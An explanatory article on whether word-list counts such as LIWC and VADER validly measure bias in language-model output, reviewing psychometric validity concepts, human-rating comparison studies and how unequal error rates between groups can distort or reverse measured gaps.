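# Construct validity of word-count metrics in language model bias evaluations

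## What is a word-count metric, and what would make it valid?

A word-count metric is a score computed from how often a text uses the words on a fixed list. Social scientists have scored human writing this way since the 1960s. Researchers now use the same method to audit language models, which are systems that write text in reply to a prompt. They have a model write about two groups of people, or answer users from two groups, and then count the positive words, slurs or "leadership" words in each set of texts. They often report a difference in the counts as bias.

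Word-count metrics are attractive because a computer can score huge numbers of replies cheaply, anyone can read the word list, and two auditors who apply the same list to the same texts will get the same number. It is harder to say what that number measures. Bias, disrespect and warmth are constructs, which are things that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct, and a word count needs that support as much as an intelligence test does.

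### How a list becomes a score

Researchers call the list a lexicon. It contains whole words and often word stems, which match any word that begins with them. For example, the stem *happi-* matches "happier" and "happiness", but the shorter stem *happ-* also matches "happen".

The best-known program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which comes with more than 100 built-in lists for categories such as positive emotion and anger. It compares each word of a text with the lists and reports a percentage for each category:

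P = 100 × m / N

Here m is the number of words that match the category and N is the number of words in the text. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words, which scores 5.0%. A 100-word reply with five such words gets the same score.

A plain percentage treats every listed word alike. Suppose one 100-word reply contains "good" twice, "great" twice and "okay" once, and another contains "okay" five times. If all three words are on the list, both replies score 5%. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, set out to fix this with a sentiment scorer in which each word carries its own weight. They asked ten people to rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the roughly 7,500 entries whose average was not zero and on which the raters did not disagree too widely.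 "Okay" came out at 0.9, "good" at 1.9, "great" at 3.1 and "horrible" at −2.5. With weights like these, an auditor can average over the matched words:

V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

The first reply now scores 10.9 / 5 = 2.18 and the second 0.9. VADER itself works slightly differently. According to its *About the Scoring*, it adds up the weights, adjusts them by rules (for negation and emphasis, among other things) and squeezes the total into a range from −1 to +1. None of these steps divides by the length of the text, so a long, mildly positive reply can score close to +1 just because it is long.

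The last step is a subtraction. The group gap is the difference in average score between the texts about, or written for, two groups:

G = (mean score for group A) − (mean score for group B)

If three replies about group A score 5%, 3% and 4%, and three about group B score 2%, 3% and 1%, the averages are 4% and 2%, so the gap is 2 percentage points.

An auditor scoring several texts can either average their percentages or pool the texts before counting, and the results can differ widely. If a 20-word reply and a 180-word reply each contain two listed words, their percentages are 10% and 1.1%, which average to 5.6%. Pooling them gives 4 words in 200, or 2%. Averaging gives a very short reply as much weight as a long one, and short replies are noisy. In a 25-word text, a single word moves the score by four percentage points, and LIWC's guide advises some scepticism about any text under 25 to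 50 words. If each word had an independent 5% chance of being on the list, the score's standard deviation would be about 2.2 points for a 100-word text and about 0.2 for a 10,000-word text. Real words cluster by topic, so the true noise is probably larger.

### What audits count

Audits of language models mostly count five sorts of wording.

| What auditors count | Examples | What they usually want to measure |
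|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words | "wonderful", "terrible" | Attitude towards a group, or tone towards a user |
| Offensive words | slurs, swear words | Toxicity or disrespect |
| Gendered words | "she", "his", "woman" | How far a model represents women and men |
| Agentic words, often set against communal ones | "ambitious", "leader"; "caring", "supportive" | Whether a text portrays someone as a leader or as a helper |
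| Partisan phrases | "death tax", "estate tax" | Political slant |

Anyone can count the slurs in a reply, but an auditor has to infer from that count how disrespectful the reply is.

### From construct to measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call this step operationalisation and stress that it always requires assumptions. Their simplest example is using income to measure socioeconomic status. Income is clearly related to status, but measuring status by income underestimates it for an artist with a large inheritance and a small income. Someone who forgets that income is a stand-in will not notice the error. They think computer scientists are especially prone to this because the field tends to treat the measure and the construct as the same thing.

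The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that a tester needs construct validation whenever no outside standard fully defines the quality in question. In their invented example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The result needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the same result could also mean that it measures academic ambition. More evidence can help to choose between the two. The test also correlates .45 with classmates' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class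 or career aims, which fits anxiety better than ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. An auditor can sketch one for a word count. If the rate of negative words measures a model's disrespect, it should be higher in replies that readers find insulting. It should also rise when a prompt tells the model to be rude, but not just because a user asked about a funeral.

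One of their methods is to validate a scale by showing that it separates groups already expected to differ. For example, a scale of attitudes to the church should separate churchgoers from other people. This method needs care in an audit, because the auditor usually does not know beforehand whether a model treats two groups differently. If the metric finds a gap between the groups, the auditor cannot use that same gap to show that the metric works.

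*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test that produced it. A word list is therefore never valid in general. Decades of work with LIWC on human writing may support some interpretations of its scores, but an auditor who interprets the same percentages differently has to defend that interpretation separately.

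Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, think auditors don't need to agree on what bias is, and point out that research on intelligence has advanced without a single accepted definition. But they do ask researchers to be explicit about their assumptions. Cronbach and Meehl had explained why this matters. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't.

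### Kinds of evidence

Suppose an auditor counts negative words in a chatbot's replies in order to measure disrespect towards users.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Messick named two ways a measure can fail to do this, and a single word list can easily fail in both. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the measure is too narrow. A list of negative words, for example, misses condescension, which is often phrased as a compliment ("you're surprisingly articulate"). The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where the measure is too broad and picks up things outside the construct. For example, "pain" and "cancer" raise the count in courteous medical advice.

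Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER's scores for a set of tweets correlated .881 with the average sentiment rating of 20 people, about as well as a single human rater's did (.888). This is good evidence that VADER measures sentiment in tweets, but it does not show that VADER measures disrespect in a chatbot's replies, because the raters judged only sentiment.

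Evidence for a metric's validity also depends on what the metric is compared with. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity on one scale, where agreement between very similar methods shows reliability and agreement between very different methods shows validity. Two sentiment lexicons are similar methods, and their word lists can overlap. Hutto and Gilbert drew on LIWC and two other older lexicons when they assembled candidate words for VADER, so agreement between VADER and LIWC comes partly from shared words. A human rating is a more independent check, but it can also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a psychiatrist who rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. They doubted that this was a better sample of rigidity than counting dots in a drawing,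 which was the test under study.

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with things it should not capture. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, on the whole no more strongly than with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little reason to think the test measured a separate ability. A negative-word count would fail similarly if it tracked illness as a topic as closely as it tracked rated disrespect. Lexicons can also create such associations by listing a word in more than one category. LIWC lists "celebrate" under both positive emotion and achievement, so each use of the word raises both scores, whatever the writer meant.

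Cronbach and Meehl showed how to turn such correlations into rough bounds. They imagined a creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring .40 gives 16%, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The share due to creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for a negative-word count that correlated .60 with rated disrespect and .40 with topic, provided that topic and disrespect are unrelated. The range is wide, but it is more informative than simply calling the metric "validated".

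A score has predictive validity if it predicts something related to the construct that was not used to compute the score. For example, a count of negative words in replies would have some predictive validity if users who received more of them complained more or gave up sooner. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from the usual test in machine learning, where a model has to predict its own target on held-out examples. A model could predict LIWC scores perfectly without showing that those scores predict anything else.

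Reliability is the remaining kind, and the easiest to mistake for the whole. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a paper on language models as judges of text, explains it through error: *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. In those terms a score has three parts:

score = construct + systematic error + random error

Scoring the same reply twice adds no random error, because LIWC returns the same percentage both times. Random error comes from the replies, since a model usually produces different words when it answers the same prompt twice. An auditor can shrink this error towards zero by averaging over more replies, but the systematic error stays the same. For example, counting negative words in a million answers to medical questions would give a very precise estimate of something that is largely the frequency of illness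 words. If the systematic error differs between two groups, that difference becomes part of the measured gap between them.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case in which a poor proxy did real damage. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care using software that treated predicted costs as a measure of need. Costs are easy to record and fairly easy to predict, but Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed. More accurate cost records would not have fixed this problem. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

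A word count can also be less reliable than it looks. One test of reliability, from Jacobs and Wallach, is whether similar inputs give similar outputs. "The plan is good" and "the plan is not bad" mean nearly the same thing, but a plain count records one positive word for the first and one negative word for the second. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that high internal consistency, where the words on a list rise and fall together, can lower validity. A leadership list made up of "lead", "leader", "leading" and "leadership" would be very consistent but would miss most of what leaders do.

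### One emotion count, three constructs

Emotion words show how much depends on the interpretation, because researchers use the same count to stand for at least three different things.

LIWC's developers treat emotion words as evidence of the writer's state, reasoning that someone who uses "happy", "excited" and "elated" a lot is probably feeling happy. They acknowledge that single words can mislead, since "mad" counts as anger even in "he's mad for her". But they argue that these errors seldom matter in a long text, because a writer in a good mood will also use other positive words and few angry ones. This argument depends on the writer's mood showing in many words at once. Applying it to a language model requires what van der Wal and colleagues call a translation step, in which the researcher specifies what in the model corresponds to the human characteristic. An auditor therefore cannot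 rely on the evidence linking emotion words to human moods without first saying what a mood would be in a model.

VADER's validation instead compares its scores with how positive or negative people find a text. This supports interpreting a score as the reader's impression, but doesn't test what the writer felt. That interpretation is easier to apply to model output, since people can rate a chatbot's reply as they rate a tweet. Researchers still have to collect those ratings, because Hutto and Gilbert tested only tweets, reviews and newspaper editorials.

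The third construct, which most bias audits are meant to measure, is the treatment of a group. It can differ from the other two. For example, a reply to a bereaved user might say, "I'm so sorry for your terrible loss. Grief like this is painful." The reply contains many negative words, but it treats the user well. A person who wrote it might be sad or calm, and readers would call the subject sad and the message kind. "Women like her are wonderful at tidying up after the real engineers" demeans women despite containing a strongly positive word.

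To validate a word count as a measure of a writer's state, researchers can compare it with what people report about their feelings. To validate it as a measure of a reader's impression, they need ratings of the text. To validate it as a measure of how a group is treated, they need judgements of how the text presents or serves that group, or evidence of how the text affects its members. Evidence that a count is valid for one of these uses does not show that it is valid for the others.

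### How bias tests define what they measure

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, checked how often researchers spell out such choices. From 406 papers, they kept 77 that proposed a way to test language models for social bias with prompts or templates. These papers contained 90 tests. For each test, they recorded how its designers described the bias, what they thought a good model would do, and how they turned this into a measurement.

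Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not tell what bias the designers had in mind in 11% of the tests, or what the model ought to do in 22%. The validity of such tests cannot be judged, because an auditor who has not said what harm is at stake cannot show that a sentiment score measures it. For 71% of the tests, the designers did not explain why they chose particular words to represent demographic groups, and for 20% they did not list the words. In addition, 68% of the tests examined only a general-purpose model rather than a particular application of it, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study showing a clear link between bias in the model and bias in its applications for systems that generate text.

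The finding closest to word counts concerns sentiment. In 23 of the tests (26%), the designers measured bias by checking whether text that mentions marginalised groups has lower sentiment than text that does not. They rarely examined whether low sentiment means harm, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues doubt that it generally does. Saying that a group "likes partying" is positive in sentiment but may lower the group's regard, meaning how good or bad the text makes the group look. Praising a group as caring or good at maths can repeat a stereotype, and many stereotypes about food or dress are neutral in sentiment.

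The review behind these percentages stops in 2023, most of the papers were read by only one reviewer, and judging whether a description is "unclear" is partly subjective, though the reviewers say they tried to be generous. We also can't tell from the 26% how many auditors used word lists, since many sentiment scores come from trained classifiers. But the objection applies to both kinds of score, because it concerns the step from sentiment to harm, not how auditors compute sentiment.

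Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also question the assumption behind many of these tests that every group should get an equal score. A model that produces equally nasty text about two groups has a group gap of zero, but a company might still not want to release it. They suggest that it may be right to require positive content for some uses, such as writing for children, in which case the level of the score matters as well as the gap.

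## Do emotion-word counts agree with human readers?

Psychologists have compared emotion-word counts with human judgement since the 1990s, mostly using LIWC. The counts can usually distinguish a set of sad texts from a set of amusing ones, but they are much worse at identifying the individual words or articles that a reader would call emotional.

### How LIWC's developers built and tested its lists

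LIWC's emotion lists began as people's opinions about single words. According to Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*, the developers took words from mood questionnaires, Roget's Thesaurus and dictionaries, then had groups of three to six judges brainstorm more. Three judges reviewed each list, and two of the three had to agree to keep, add or remove a word. In a further round, the judges sorted words into narrower categories, with agreement ranging from 93% to 100%. For the 2007 version, four judges also checked the 2,000 most common words in a large collection of texts for words missing from the lists.

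The judges' high agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they worked from lists. They could agree that "hurt" belongs under negative emotion without considering how often people use it to describe physical pain.

In the developers' own test on whole texts, from 1996, Pennebaker and Francis had 72 first-year students write on three consecutive days. About half wrote about their deepest thoughts and feelings on coming to college, and the rest described an object or event unemotionally. Four judges rated the essays, and the researchers correlated the ratings with LIWC's percentages. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation in the ratings that the word count explains.

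| Category | Correlation with judges | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Family | .87 | 76% |
| Friends | .70 | 49% |
| Positive emotion | .41 | 17% |
| Anxiety | .38 | 14% |
| Negative emotion | .31 | 10% |
| Anger | .22 | 5% |
| Sadness | .07 | under 1% |

Pennebaker and colleagues describe the counts and ratings as "highly correlated" and conclude that LIWC successfully measures positive and negative emotion. That seems generous for the emotion categories, and the correlation of .07 for sadness is close to zero. The sample of 72 writers is also small, so a correlation of .41 is compatible with a true value from about .2 to .6. The 2007 manual reprints these figures, but they come from the 1996 experiment and so apply to an early version of the word lists.

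The topic categories did far better than the emotion categories, probably because it is hard to write about your family without words like "mother" and "brother" but easy to write a sad essay without the word "sad". Zhao, Jiao and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in Chinese in *Evaluating the Validity of Simplified Chinese Version of LIWC*. They told three trained raters to judge what a text meant rather than look for particular words. On 60 personal blog posts, LIWC's counts correlated with the raters' judgments at .84 for money and .73 for death, but only .27 to .46 for the five emotion categories.

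### Sad texts and sad writers

The emotion lists look better when researchers arrange for the texts to differ in emotion. Kahn, Tobin and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, ran three such experiments. In the first, people wrote about sad or amusing memories, and LIWC's emotion counts differed between the two sets in the expected ways. In the second, people watched film clips chosen to make them sad or amused, and the counts again separated their written reactions. The third experiment repeated the film result, but the counts were generally only weakly related to measures of how strongly participants tend to react emotionally, how openly they express emotion, and their personality.

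Kahn and colleagues concluded that LIWC is a valid measure of the verbal expression of emotion. Their experiments support this conclusion under Cronbach and Meehl's method, which compares groups already expected to differ. But the test was easy because sad and amusing memories differ sharply in tone. They probably also differ in topic (funerals and practical jokes, for example), so a list of topic words might have separated them too.

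Tracking one person's feelings from hour to hour is harder. In *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 students wore audio recorders for a week and reported their emotions four times a day, yielding 1,579 usable observations. LIWC's emotion scores for their speech were not significantly associated with the feelings they reported. Diaries gave somewhat better results. For *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries*, Tov, Ng and colleagues collected entries from 206 people daily for three weeks and from another 139 people twice a week for eight weeks. Negative-emotion counts tracked reported negative emotion in both groups, but positive-emotion counts tracked reported positive emotion only in the first.

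Word counts may track feelings weakly because the word list is flawed, or because people often hide what they feel or talk about something else. Kross and colleagues separated these explanations in a 2018 study of 311 Facebook users, which *The Language of Well-Being* summarises. LIWC's scores for the users' posts did not track how they said they felt around the time of posting, but ratings by human judges who read the same posts did. So the posts contained information about the writers' feelings that the word count missed.

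### Checking the count word by word

To find out how many of the counted words actually express emotion, an auditor needs someone to read them in context, because these correlations don't measure that. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) used 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. Trained coders had marked emotional expression in the text, taking care to separate, for example, physical exhaustion from emotional exhaustion. Two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another pair reviewed a third of the text and reached 0.69.

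LIWC 2015 marked 6.1% of the words as emotional, while the coders marked 1.8%. These two percentages alone put a ceiling on precision, the share of flagged words that are true cases. Even if LIWC had found every word the coders marked, its precision could not have been higher than

1.8 / 6.1 = 0.295, or about 30%

LIWC missed about a tenth of the words the coders had marked (its sensitivity was 0.904). It flagged about 10,100 words, but the coders had marked only about 2,700 of them, so its precision was 27%.

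LIWC's false-positive rate was only 4.5%, but the coders saw no emotion in more than 98% of the words, so false positives far outnumbered the words the coders marked as emotional. Precision therefore depends on how much emotion the text contains. McDonnell and colleagues point out that cancer patients express more emotion than healthy people, so precision would probably be lower elsewhere. If coders marked only 0.5% of the words in a less emotional text, and LIWC's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 9%.

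These figures probably make LIWC look worse than it is, because when a sentence expressed emotion, the coders categorised only the word that most acutely captured it. For example, in "I was scared and miserable and I cried all night", a coder might choose "miserable", while LIWC could reasonably count "scared", "miserable" and "cried". Two of LIWC's three hits would then be scored as errors. If the text really contained two emotion words for every one that the coders marked, the ceiling on precision would be 59% instead of 30%. Measuring the size of this effect would require recoding the text to mark every emotion word.

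Precision also varied between categories. For LIWC 2015, it was 50% for anxiety, 37% for negative emotion as a whole and 21% for positive emotion. The low precision for positive emotion is a concern for auditors, who often count positive words. One known source of error is "like", which earlier versions counted as positive wherever it appeared. LIWC 2015 counts it only in phrases such as "I like" or "they like".

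The correlation between LIWC 2015 and the coders was .55 for overall emotion, .43 for positive emotion and .54 for negative emotion. McDonnell and colleagues treated each word as a separate case, so these figures measure agreement about individual words and are not comparable to the .41 that Pennebaker and Francis found for whole essays. They do show that a correlation can look respectable even when precision is 27%.

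Bantum and Owen (2009) had earlier analyzed the same women's writing in *Evaluating the Validity of Computerized Content Analysis Programs*. They found that LIWC had a sensitivity of .88 and a precision of .31. A rival program, Psychiatric Content Analysis and Diagnosis, did worse on both, with .83 and .19. McDonnell and colleagues reused the earlier study's coding as well as its texts, so the two papers count as a single test of LIWC.

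### Why longer lists lowered precision

LIWC's developers nearly tripled the size of its dictionary between 2001 and 2015. The oldest version agreed best with the human coders, although McDonnell and colleagues had expected the newest to.

| Version | Dictionary entries | Words flagged as emotional | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC 2001 | 2,300 | 4.8% | .858 | .326 |
| LIWC 2007 | 4,500 | 6.1% | .896 | .268 |
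| LIWC 2015 | about 6,400 | 6.1% | .904 | .270 |

A longer list will almost always catch more of the true cases. But the most obvious emotion words are on the list from the start, so later additions tend to be words that only sometimes express emotion. The 2007 version, for instance, added "confident", "resolve", "joke" and "openness". It therefore counts "resolve" when a patient writes that she hopes to resolve a billing problem, though she is expressing little emotion.

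Based on the percentages in the table, the 2015 version flagged about 2,150 more words than the 2001 version, but only about 140 more of the words that the coders had marked. That is about one in sixteen of the extra hits. The coding rule may make this share look too low, because the coders left the second and third emotion words in a sentence unmarked, and a longer list finds more of those words.

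Whether a longer word list is worth the extra false alarms depends on its purpose. McDonnell and colleagues note that someone screening messages for suicide risk may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real case. An auditor who compares averages doesn't have that reason to prefer the longer list.

### Sentiment lists on news

Newspaper articles are a different kind of test because the question is usually the article's tone, not its writer's feelings. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) used Dutch economic news, which should be fairly easy to judge because almost everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad. In the study, 22 student coders judged the tone of 4,640 headlines and 1,426 full articles from the first half of 2015. The researchers then scored the same texts with five ready-made sentiment tools, including the Dutch LIWC, and with a list of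 65 hope and fear words that two researchers had compiled for economic news.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. By convention, researchers want an alpha of at least .80, or .667 for tentative conclusions. The human coders reached .80 with one another on headlines and .69 on full articles. No tool's agreement with the coders was above .35.

| Method | Headlines | Full articles |
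|---|---|---|
| LIWC | .23 | .35 |
| Polyglot | .25 | .26 |
| DANEW | .22 | .15 |
| SentiStrength | .18 | .16 |
| Pattern | .17 | .09 |
| 65-word list | .07 | .25 |
| Average of the four best ready-made tools | .30 | .32 |

The tools did not agree much with one another either. Agreement on full articles was highest between LIWC and Polyglot, at only .36, and was .07 between SentiStrength and Pattern. Two researchers could therefore score the same articles with different tools and reach different conclusions. Boukes and colleagues also found that the 65-word list did about as well on full articles as Polyglot and better than three of the other tools, which have far larger dictionaries. It did badly on headlines because most contained none of its words.

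LIWC over-counted emotion in the cancer patients' writing, but it missed most of the negative headlines. The coders called 1,524 headlines negative, while LIWC labelled only 471 as negative. Of those labels, 62% were correct, so LIWC found 19% of the negative headlines. A headline is so short that it may contain no listed word, and the result also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose between neutral and negative. An auditor therefore can't assume that a list that over-counts emotion in one kind of text will over-count it in another.

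The coders and the tools disagreed partly because they measured different things. The coders judged tone "with regards to the economy", whereas the tools added up the positive and negative words in the whole text, whatever those words described. If an article reported good growth figures and then spent several paragraphs on a bank robbery, the coders might rate it positive and the tools negative. A bias audit has the same problem whenever it is meant to measure how a text treats a group but scores every word in the text.

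Van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes (2021), in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, extended the comparison to trained coders, crowd workers, many dictionaries and machine learning, again on Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning did worse than they did but clearly better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity. The two Dutch studies are weak evidence about other kinds of text because they share an author, a language and a subject. They better support the claim that a published word list can fail on a new kind of text even when the task looks simple.

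### When averaging helps

Defenders of word counts reasonably answer much of this criticism by arguing that the mistakes may cancel out over many texts. Researchers rarely care about the tone of one article. They usually want to know whether coverage became gloomier over a year, or whether one set of texts is warmer than another.

Boukes and colleagues tested this by averaging the scores for each day and each week before comparing them with the coders' averages. For full articles, LIWC's correlation with the coders rose from .37 for single articles to .53 for days and .59 for weeks. For headlines, it rose from .26 to .60. The 65-word list improved from .26 to .63 on full articles. These are real gains, but with only 22 weeks of data, a correlation of .60 could reflect a true value anywhere from about .2 to .8. Averaging did not help some other tools. On full articles, Pattern went from .11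 to .09 and DANEW from .18 to −.15. Averaging helps only when a score already carries a reasonable amount of signal in single texts.

Zhao and colleagues also found that LIWC did better on pooled posts than on single ones. When they pooled a month of posts for each of 60 users of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, LIWC's emotion counts correlated .33 to .57 with human ratings. On single posts, LIWC detected emotion too often to be reliable. The researchers suggest counting the posts that contain at least one listed word instead of counting the words.

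A little algebra shows what has to be true for averaging to work. Let *p* be the share of words in a set of texts that really express emotion, *s* the list's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Over enough text, the share of words that the list flags will settle at

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If *s* and *f* are the same for the texts about group A and group B, the group gap in flagged words is

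gap = (s − f) × (p for A − p for B)

With LIWC 2015's figures from the cancer study, s − f is 0.904 − 0.045, or about 0.86. Suppose that 2.8% of the words about group A really express emotion, and 1.8% of those about group B. LIWC would flag about 6.9% and 6.0%. Both levels are far too high, and most of the flagged words don't express emotion, but the measured gap is 0.9 points, close to the true gap of 1. The defenders are right in this case, since a precision below 40% barely distorts the gap.

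Now suppose the true share is 1.8% for both groups, but the false-positive rate is 5.5% for texts about group A and 4.5% for texts about group B, perhaps because the texts about A more often discuss illness. LIWC would report about 7.0% and 6.0%. This gap is slightly larger than before, even though the true shares are equal, and adding more texts would not shrink it. So averaging works when the word list makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates for both groups. An auditor can check this only by having people read a sample of texts about each group.

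Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, show that dictionary scores can give different results even when computed on a very large number of articles. They computed 37 scores for more than 2.2 million *New York Times* articles published between 1980 and 2006, and used each score to test whether extremes in news sentiment are followed by extremes in the US president's approval rating. The statistical significance of the result varied widely with the score, so a researcher could have picked a dictionary to suit almost any conclusion. Not all of the 37 scores were designed to measure sentiment, and the study had no human ratings to show which result was right.

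Chan and colleagues also describe a mistake that averaging would not remove. One widely used sentiment dictionary lists "trump" as a positive word, since the verb means "to beat". A simple count therefore scores "Trump is bad" as neutral, because the positive and negative words cancel, but "Hillary is bad" as negative.

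## How can a word count mislead when two groups are compared?

Unequal error rates can create a gap where none exists. They can also reverse a real gap, making the group that a model treats worse appear to be treated better.

### How unequal errors reverse a gap

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot is disrespectful to users from two groups, and flags every reply that contains a word from a list of negative words. The equation for flagged words also holds for flagged replies:

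q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here *q* is the share of replies that the list flags, *p* is the share that really are disrespectful, and *s* and *f* are again the list's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If the list has the same error rates for both groups, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. This factor is positive for any list that flags disrespectful replies more often than other replies, so the observed gap may be smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. For example, if 12% of the replies to group A and 10% of those to group B are disrespectful, and the list has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the auditor observes 14% and 12.5%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points instead of the true 2.

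Now suppose the list's false-positive rate is 10% for group B and still 5% for group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are disrespectful | 12% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Replies flagged correctly | 9.6% | 8% |
| Replies flagged by mistake | 4.4% | 9% |
| All replies flagged | 14% | 17% |

The auditor would conclude that the chatbot is more disrespectful to group B, when it is more disrespectful to group A. The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The list would correctly classify 91% of replies in a test with an equal number from each group. With 10,000 replies per group, the standard error of the gap would be about half a percentage point, so the false 3-point gap would look highly statistically significant.

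A much smaller difference in errors is enough to reverse the gap. If the false-positive rate is 5% for group A, it only has to exceed 6.7% for group B. Differences in sensitivity matter less here. With a false-positive rate of 5% for both groups, sensitivity for group A would have to fall from 80% to below 67.5% to reverse the gap. The false-positive rate matters more because it applies to the roughly 90% of replies that are not disrespectful, while sensitivity applies only to the other 10%. False positives should therefore be an auditor's main concern when measuring something rare.

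Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect diagnoses. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the example of a diagnostic record with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If 25% of patients have the disease, the records will also show 25%, because the missed cases and false alarms cancel out. So an auditor can't validate a word list by showing that it flags about as many replies as human readers do. Goldstein and colleagues also argue that the most defensible default is to assume unequal errors, since validation samples are usually too small to establish that the errors are equal. An auditor who knows both error rates for each group can solve the equation for *p*, a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

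Automated scoring tools do make more errors on some groups' text than on others'. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared human labels for 448,000 comments on news sites with those from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation between these errors and disclosure was only .12. Even so, Perspective's labels produced a small negative relationship between toxicity and likes, which was absent when human labels were used. Perspective is a trained classifier, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that their argument also applies to dictionaries. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that used trained text classifiers, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall,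 but only one corrected its results for errors.

Sensitivity can differ between groups too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) filled 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups and used language models to look for hate speech in the resulting sentences. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

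In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a case in which one language model graded two others' answers to mathematics questions. The more accurate model was ahead by 0.3 percentage points, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 4.6 points behind. Since the two models were practically tied, this is better evidence that grading errors can create a gap than that they can reverse a large one.

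### Positive words in dissatisfied counties

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest demonstration with word lists. The study used 1.53 billion English tweets with known locations to compare the language of 1,208 American counties with 1.73 million responses to a Gallup telephone survey. Respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day.

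People in more satisfied counties used fewer positive words by LIWC's count, with a correlation of −.21, though one would expect them to use more. LabMT, a list of about 10,000 words that people had rated for happiness, did even worse on life satisfaction.

| Measure computed from tweets | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with happiness |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive emotion | −.21 | −.13 |
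| LIWC positive emotion without "lol", "love" and "good" | −.06 | .13 |
| LIWC negative emotion | −.32 | −.27 |
| LabMT | −.27 | −.07 |
| PERMA positive emotion, a list of less ambiguous words | .22 | .27 |
| Model trained on Facebook users' life satisfaction | .39 | .23 |
| Models trained on the county survey results | .62 | .51 |

Much of the error came from the words "lol", "love" and "good". They made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. "Lol" can signal irony, flirting or sympathy as well as amusement. When Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words, the correlation between positive word counts and happiness rose from −.13 to .13. This increase overstates how well removing them would work elsewhere, because the researchers chose the words after seeing how each one correlated with the survey results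 in the same counties. The correlation with life satisfaction also stayed slightly negative.

The supervised models, which learned from the survey results how to weight the language, reached .51 to .64 across the four survey questions. The researchers tested them on counties held out from training, but the models still had the advantage of learning from the same survey. A model that Jaidka and colleagues trained on only LIWC's 73 category scores reached .46 to .58, so the word counts contained most of the useful information. The mistake was to assume in advance that more positive words meant more well-being.

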